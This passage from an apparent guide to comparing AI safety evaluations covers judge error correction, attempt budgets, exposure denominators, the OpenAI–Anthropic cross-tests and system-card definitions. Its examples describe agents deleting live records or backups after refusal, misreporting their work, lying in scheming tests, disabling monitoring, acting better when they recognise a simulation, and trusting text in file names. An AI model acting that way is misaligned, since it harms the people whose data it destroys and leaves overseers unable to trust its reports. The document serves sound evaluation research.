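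### A judge that errs differently on each system

Even if two campaigns allow the same number of attempts, a judge can make equally safe systems look different. Let *a* be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks it wrongly counts as successes. Real successes make up *a* of the cases and contribute TPR × *a* to the reported rate. Failed attacks make up the rest and contribute FPR × (1 − *a*). On average, the judge therefore reports:

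expected rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

| | True rate | TPR | FPR | Judge's accuracy | Expected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common harm, system A | 50% | 0.76 | 0.16 | 80% | 46% |
| Common harm, system B | 50% | 0.90 | 0.30 | 80% | 60% |
| Rare harm, system A | 10% | 0.60 | 0.01 | 95% | 6.9% |
| Rare harm, system B | 10% | 0.90 | 0.05 | 95% | 13.5% |

The common-harm example comes from Chouldechova and colleagues, and the error rates shown follow from their accuracy and expected rates. The rare-harm example is invented. In it, the judge is right about 95 per cent of the time on both systems, yet it reports almost twice as many successes against system B. Equal accuracy therefore doesn't make the comparison reliable. A judge can be equally accurate on two systems while missing real harms in one, which lowers the reported rate, and raising false alarms about the other, which increases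 it.

There is evidence that judges behave this way. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. The same study shows that the choice of judge can reverse a ranking. A rule-based judge scored an attack as successful on 24 per cent of goals against Claude Haiku and 40 per cent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language model judge put the rates at 64 and 36 per cent.

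### Correcting the rate

If a team knows the judge's error rates, it can rearrange the formula to estimate the true rate:

*a* = (rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the rare harm, this gives (0.069 − 0.01) / 0.59 for system A and (0.135 − 0.05) / 0.85 for system B, which both equal 10 per cent.

The team has to measure the error rates separately for each system, on traces that people labelled without seeing the judge's answers. It shouldn't reuse the judge's precision from another campaign, because a larger share of the judge's positive labels will be wrong if the harm is rarer in the new campaign. The true and false positive rates don't depend on how common the harm is, but they can change if the new campaign contains harms that are harder to recognise.

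The correction is unstable when the harm is rare and the team has checked few harmless traces. Suppose the team estimates an FPR of 5 per cent from 5 false alarms in 100 harmless traces. The true FPR could plausibly be about 2 to 11 per cent, so the corrected rate for system B could be anywhere from 13 down to 3 per cent. With 100 false alarms in 2,000 harmless traces, the range for the corrected rate narrows to about 9 to 11 per cent. These ranges don't include the uncertainty in the TPR or in the campaign's own sample.

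The corrected rate is also unreliable when the judge is weak, because the formula divides by the difference between TPR and FPR. If they are 0.5 and 0.4, an error of 2 percentage points in the reported rate becomes an error of 20 points in the corrected one. The formula can also give a negative rate, for example when the reported rate is 4 per cent and the FPR is 5 per cent. False alarms alone could then explain every success the judge found, so the team should have people read the flagged traces instead of publishing a corrected rate of zero.

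When there are several categories, the team needs to know how often the judge gives each label to each kind of case. In this invented example, the judge labels 1,000 traces.

| Judge's label | 100 misreports | 50 omissions | 850 with no failure | Judge's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreport | 80 | 15 | 17 | 112 |
| Omission | 10 | 30 | 17 | 57 |
| No failure | 10 | 5 | 816 | 831 |

Each of the judge's totals is a sum of contributions from the three true totals. For misreports (*m*), omissions (*o*) and traces with no failure (*n*):

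112 = 0.80*m* + 0.30*o* + 0.02*n*

57 = 0.10*m* + 0.60*o* + 0.02*n*

831 = 0.10*m* + 0.10*o* + 0.96*n*

A team that knows the shares from its check set can solve these equations for the true totals, which are 100, 50 and 850. In matrix form, the team multiplies the inverse of the table of shares by the judge's totals.

This works badly when the judge can hardly distinguish two categories. In the example, it labels 80 per cent of real misreports and 30 per cent of real omissions as misreports. If five traces move from the judge's omission count to its misreport count, the estimate of true misreports rises by 5 / (0.80 − 0.30), or 10. If the shares were 50 and 45 per cent, the same five traces would raise it by 100. No correction can recover a distinction that the judge doesn't make, so the team should report the two categories together or have people separate them.

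### Separating definitions from effort, targets and tools

Once a team trusts its labels, it can examine why two campaigns differ. Suppose two laboratories, North and South, each test their own agent with 200 goals. Each goal is to make the agent misreport the outcome of its work. North publishes a success rate of 30 per cent, and South publishes 10 per cent.

| What counts as a success | North | South |
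|---|---|---|
| As published | 60 (30%) | 20 (10%) |
| Both use South's definition | 44 (22%) | 20 (10%) |
| Both use South's definition and only the first attempt | 24 (12%) | 20 (10%) |

North counted reports that lacked evidence, while South required the trace to contradict the report. Recoding North's traces under South's definition removes 16 cases. North also allowed five attempts per goal, while South allowed only one, and counting only North's first attempts removes another 20 cases. The remaining gap is 2 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from about −4 to 8, so it could easily be due to chance. These adjustments are possible only because North logged every attempt separately. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often define success ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their code, and they warn that such problems are often impossible to fix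 afterwards without very detailed logs.

The goals may still differ. North's red team may have kept goals that had worked against earlier versions of North's agent, and so tested known weaknesses, while South may have written its goals from scratch. The cleanest test would be to run both sets of goals against both agents, which would show how much, if at all, each laboratory's goals favour the other's agent.

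Tools and budgets can also matter, though not always as much as one might expect. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on tests that government AI institutes ran together. In one part, the institutes gave two models hacking exercises from two collections, Cybench and Intercode, with ten attempts per task. The choice of collection affected success more than anything else the institutes varied. Neither removing individual tools nor changing the agent's instructions had a significant effect.

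One of the models ran out of tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) on about 81 per cent of the Cybench tasks it failed, but doubling its budget from 2.5 to 5 million tokens hardly improved its results. The other model rarely hit the limit because it gave up earlier. So a difference in budget isn't enough to explain a difference in results, and a team should test the budget's effect before adjusting for it.

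The number of attempts mattered more. On Intercode, one model had both successes and failures on 45 of the 79 tasks, and the other on 39. All of these tasks would count as solved if one success were enough, but a model given a single attempt at each would succeed on only some of them. The same arithmetic applies to attacks, although these tests measured ability rather than safety.

### Exposure and denominators

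Comparing harms in ordinary use requires a different denominator, because nobody has set a fixed number of goals. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people notice and report harm, how widely people use the system, and how often each use leads to harm. They call the opportunity for harm "exposure" and estimate it separately.

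Their method starts with a question in a fixed form: how many harmful events (the risk event) occur in a given period (the timeframe) among a group (the subject) that meets a certain condition (the opportunity)? They then compare the trend in exposure with the trend in harm per exposure.

| Exposure | Harm per exposure | Mengesha and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Escalating |
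| Rising | Falling | Mitigating |
| Falling | Rising | Concentrating |
| Falling | Falling | Receding |

The choice of exposure can change the label. Suppose unauthorised deletions by a company's agents rise from 20 to 50 in a year, while total runs rise from 10,000 to 50,000. Deletions per run fall from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent, so the trend is "mitigating". But agents mostly make such deletions after the system has refused them permission, as in the shop's trace. If runs with a refusal rise only from 1,000 to 2,000, deletions per run with a refusal rise from 2 to 2.5 per cent, and the trend is "escalating". Both calculations are correct, but an engineer who works on the agents' behaviour needs the second, because it shows that the agents have become slightly worse at accepting a refusal.

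Mengesha and colleagues also grade the evidence behind each estimate. The best evidence is direct measurement from an authoritative source, followed by a combination of partial sources, then expert judgement. If experts can't agree, or their plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate.

Their case study shows that raw counts can mislead badly. They asked how often chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in conversations where US users sought support. A language model searched the AI Incident Database and found 2 matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. It estimated that these covered 2 harmful conversations in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Of the 12 records for 2025, six described individual cases, three were safety tests, and three were composite accounts, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI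 about its users. The number of records rose sixfold and the estimated harms at least five-thousandfold, but neither increase is evidence that a given conversation had become more dangerous.

Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute values because a bias that stays the same over time mostly cancels out. This doesn't work for comparisons between laboratories, whose biases can differ. If one laboratory reads every trace and another waits for user complaints, the first will report more harm per run even if their agents behave identically. Converting an attack success rate into an expected number of real harms also requires knowing how often attackers try.

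### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results that August. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models and said it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons".

In one of its jailbreak tests, the automatic grader made more mistakes on some systems than on others. The test used 60 forbidden questions with about 20 variations each, and the grader scored how harmful the answers were. The Claude models did slightly worse than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Researchers read a large selection of the errors and concluded that the grader caused most of the gap. It handled blunt refusals well but often misjudged answers that steered the user towards something harmless, and it made this mistake more often with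 the Claude models. For example, a landlord asked how to word the exclusion of disabled tenants. Opus 4 listed lawful criteria, such as credit history, and told him to apply them to everyone, but the grader scored this as a failure.

The testing also did not target all models equally. In one test, OpenAI replayed conversations that its red-teamers had found by attacking OpenAI's own models, so the test could miss weaknesses specific to Claude. The Claude models did better than o3, but OpenAI noted that this was to be expected given where the examples came from.

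Settings also affected the results. OpenAI's models accept a "developer message", a separate layer of instructions that the Claude models didn't have, so OpenAI left it out of the main comparison. In a test where models had to tutor students without revealing answers, adding the message raised GPT-4.1's score to above 0.75 and o3's to above 0.98. Leaving it out gives both companies' models the same inputs, but including it is closer to how businesses use OpenAI's models. Readers may reasonably want either figure, so they need to know which setting was used.

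OpenAI also tested for "scheming" in 13 simulated environments, running each 100 times and averaging the rates. It looked for misaligned actions and later lies about them, and found almost no difference between the two companies' models. Nearly all the scenarios had been developed against OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, which again makes direct comparison difficult.

OpenAI's definition of lying, providing information that the model "knows to be false", could also skew comparisons between models. Evidence of what a model knows usually comes from its written reasoning. OpenAI observed that o3 was typically explicit when it planned to lie, while Opus 4 often avoided such language even when it acted deceptively. A coder who requires evidence that the model knew its statement was false could count more lies by o3 than by Opus 4 for the same behaviour. A category based on the mismatch between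 a model's report and the trace would apply equally to both models.

Some of Anthropic's categories, such as "Whistleblowing" and "Bizarre Behavior", covered specialised areas outside OpenAI's usual tests, so the two sets of results can't be combined into one table. Findings that both sets of tests support are the most reliable, because different goals and graders are less likely to share the same bias. For example, VentureBeat reports that both companies found reasoning models better at resisting jailbreaks than general chat models such as GPT-4.1. This agreement on the direction of a difference is better evidence than either company's exact rates.

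### The joint tests by government institutes

The other part of Seah and colleagues' exercise tested whether agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud. Institutes from several countries gave two agents the same 156 tasks in English and eight other languages. People and two judge models labelled the results.

On average, the larger agent passed about 46 per cent of the tasks and the smaller one about 23 per cent, but passing means something different for each kind of task. If the user asks for something malicious, the agent passes only by refusing outright. If the task is harmless but lacks details, the agent passes by completing it safely or asking for clarification, and fails if it does something harmful, refuses, or can't work its tools. About 30 per cent of the harmless tasks in English ended in execution failures. An agent that is bad at using its tools would therefore get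 a low safety score even if it had done nothing harmful. Seah and colleagues recommend separate pass rates for each kind of task and extra measures that distinguish technical failures from unsafe behaviour.

How unclear cases are counted also affects the pass rate. Annotators could mark a task "NA" when they couldn't assess it, but the rate is still calculated over all tasks. If an annotator passes 60 of 156 tasks, fails 60 and marks 36 "NA", the pass rate is 38 per cent. Excluding the "NA" tasks would make it 50 per cent. Some annotators chose "NA" more readily, while others forced a pass or fail. Because different institutes labelled different languages, part of any difference between languages could come from the annotators' habits.

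The judges disagreed with the human labels on 15 to 36 per cent of tasks for one model and 23 to 41 per cent for the other, depending on the language. They were usually more lenient than people, for instance when an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. Both were stricter than people for Mandarin Chinese. A comparison of languages based on a judge's labels would therefore reflect differences in the judge's labelling as well as in the agents' behaviour. The disagreement rates aren't enough to correct for this, because a 30 per cent rate could be all missed harms, all false alarms, or a mix.

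The comparison between the two agents is more reliable, because within each language they faced the same tasks under the same annotation arrangements. The larger agent did better in every language. Comparisons between languages are weaker, because the report covers only one run per agent in each language, and a pass rate of 46 per cent on 156 tasks has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

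The institutes' network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), has since published guidance on such comparisons. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends always using the same scoring criteria, rubrics and graders. It allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to measure the best each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another. This is sound advice, but a shared grader can still favour some models, as OpenAI's did. The guidance does not cover red teaming or agent evaluations. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will give particular attention to agents in its next round of guidance.

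### What system cards count as misbehaviour

Most published figures on agent misbehaviour come from system cards, the reports that laboratories release with new models. Several cards and a risk report from 2026 show how differently OpenAI and Anthropic define misbehaviour.

| Document | Wording | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 | A tendency to "go beyond the user's intent" | GPT-5.5 |
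| OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra | Respecting safety and security boundaries and "staying within its authorized scope" | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Anthropic's card for Sonnet 5 | Separate measures, including "constitutional adherence" and "self-initiated risky behavior" | Sonnet 4.6 |
| Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1 | "Overall misaligned behavior" in an automated audit | An Opus model |

OpenAI also grades misbehaviour by severity. According to NeuralTrust, a security company, the GPT-5.6 card defines level 3 as behaviour a reasonable user "would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without approval or disabling monitoring systems. In a risk report, Anthropic considers actions that are "contrary to Claude's constitution" or plainly undesirable to anyone, even if the model doesn't intend to increase the risk. The constitution is Anthropic's account of how its models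 should behave.

The shop agent that deleted 212 live customer records would probably count under both definitions. But if a manager asks an agent to backdate a safety inspection and it does, the user expected the action and doesn't object to it. The action therefore falls outside the wording of OpenAI's level 3, although other OpenAI policies may forbid it. It could easily be contrary to Anthropic's constitution. Counts under the two definitions aren't interchangeable, because OpenAI's is based on the user's reaction and Anthropic's on the company's rules.

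Comparisons within a single card are much safer. OpenAI ran a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. This supports the claim that Astra did better than Sol on these tasks. However, flags at the two lowest severity levels were almost equally common for both models, so the comparison depends on the severity threshold. OpenAI also names evaluation awareness as a limitation. If Astra recognises simulations more often than Sol and behaves better when it does, the improvement in real use will be smaller.

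Combining comparisons from successive cards is riskier. OpenAI had found GPT-5.6 more likely than GPT-5.5 to overstep its user's intent in coding tasks, though both did so rarely. If Sol's rate were three times GPT-5.5's and Astra's were half of Sol's, Astra's would still be 50 per cent higher than GPT-5.5's. Readers can work out how Astra compares with GPT-5.5 only if all three models faced the same tasks and the same monitor. The Astra card also introduced a new suite of alignment tests, so older models have results on those tests only if OpenAI ran them again.

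Anthropic's cards have a similar problem because the reference model varies. Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 was better than Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures, but less aligned than its more capable recent models. It described Mythos 5 as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, and later called Mythos 5.1 a slight regression on overall misaligned behaviour. These comparisons rank some models within one company's tests, but readers can't use them to tell whether Mythos 5.1 misbehaves more or less often than GPT-6 Astra, because the two models' cards share neither a definition nor a set of tasks.

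When a laboratory changes its tests, it could run the previous model on the new suite and the new model on the old one. Readers could then see whether both suites show the same change between the models. Anthropic plans to publish findings about its models' behaviour regularly, beyond what its system cards contain. These reports would be most useful for tracking trends if they repeated some measures each time.

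### Red teaming without rates

Not every red-team campaign needs to produce a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt campaigns that look for examples of bad behaviour, including kinds nobody had thought of. One trace in which an agent deletes a company's backups proves that this can happen, regardless of how many runs the campaign included, and an engineer can start on a repair the same day.

Strict measurement could make a red-team campaign worse, because fixed goals and attempts would force testers to move on from unexpected weaknesses. A tester who notices that an agent trusts text in file names should drop the planned goals and pursue that weakness. The sample can then no longer be used to estimate frequencies, but this is how testers find new categories.

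The report of a discovery campaign should describe each failure, the system version and settings, the steps to reproduce it, and whether a fix worked. It shouldn't present the findings as percentages. If 12 of 20 findings involve file names, the testers may have spent most of their time on file names. A campaign that finds nothing proves little unless readers know how hard the team looked. Once the team has described a new failure well enough to write a codebook entry, it can freeze the definition and run a separate campaign to measure how often the failure occurs.

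### A checklist for a comparable report

Evaluators have no agreed template for publishing results. UK AISI reported that participants in one of the network's meetings had not agreed on how flexible such templates should be. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government, proposes general disclosure principles to make results easier to compare. To be comparable with other teams' reports, a report on agent failures should contain at least the following.

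| Item | What to publish |
|---|---|
| Codebook version | Its name and number, with any local rules for borderline cases |
| Unit | Whether the counts refer to steps, traces, goals or incidents, and the threshold for including a case |
| Goals | Who wrote them, and which systems the team used to develop or select them |
| Attempts per goal | The number allowed, the result of each, and the success rate for one attempt as well as for the maximum |
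| Settings | Model version, tools, budgets, temperature, and which safeguards were on |
| Denominator | The number of goals, runs or other exposures, and how the rate treats "cannot tell" |
| Judge error by system | True and false positive rates for each system, with the counts behind them |
| Agreement by category | Alpha for each category, from labels given before discussion, with the table of counts |
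| Shared traces | Labels from both teams on the same traces, drawn from both systems |

A laboratory may have good reason to withhold a working attack or a dangerous prompt, but it can still publish the number of attempts and the judge's error rates.

Shared traces take the most work to arrange, but they are the only item that directly shows whether two teams apply a category the same way. Suppose North and South each contribute 100 random traces, and both teams label all 200. If North's coders find 60 misreports and South's find 40, the teams need to settle that difference before they compare their agents. They should also compare their labels separately for each agent's traces, because coders may be stricter with agents they don't know. If neither laboratory can release its traces, each could send two coders to label traces at the other and bring back only the labels.
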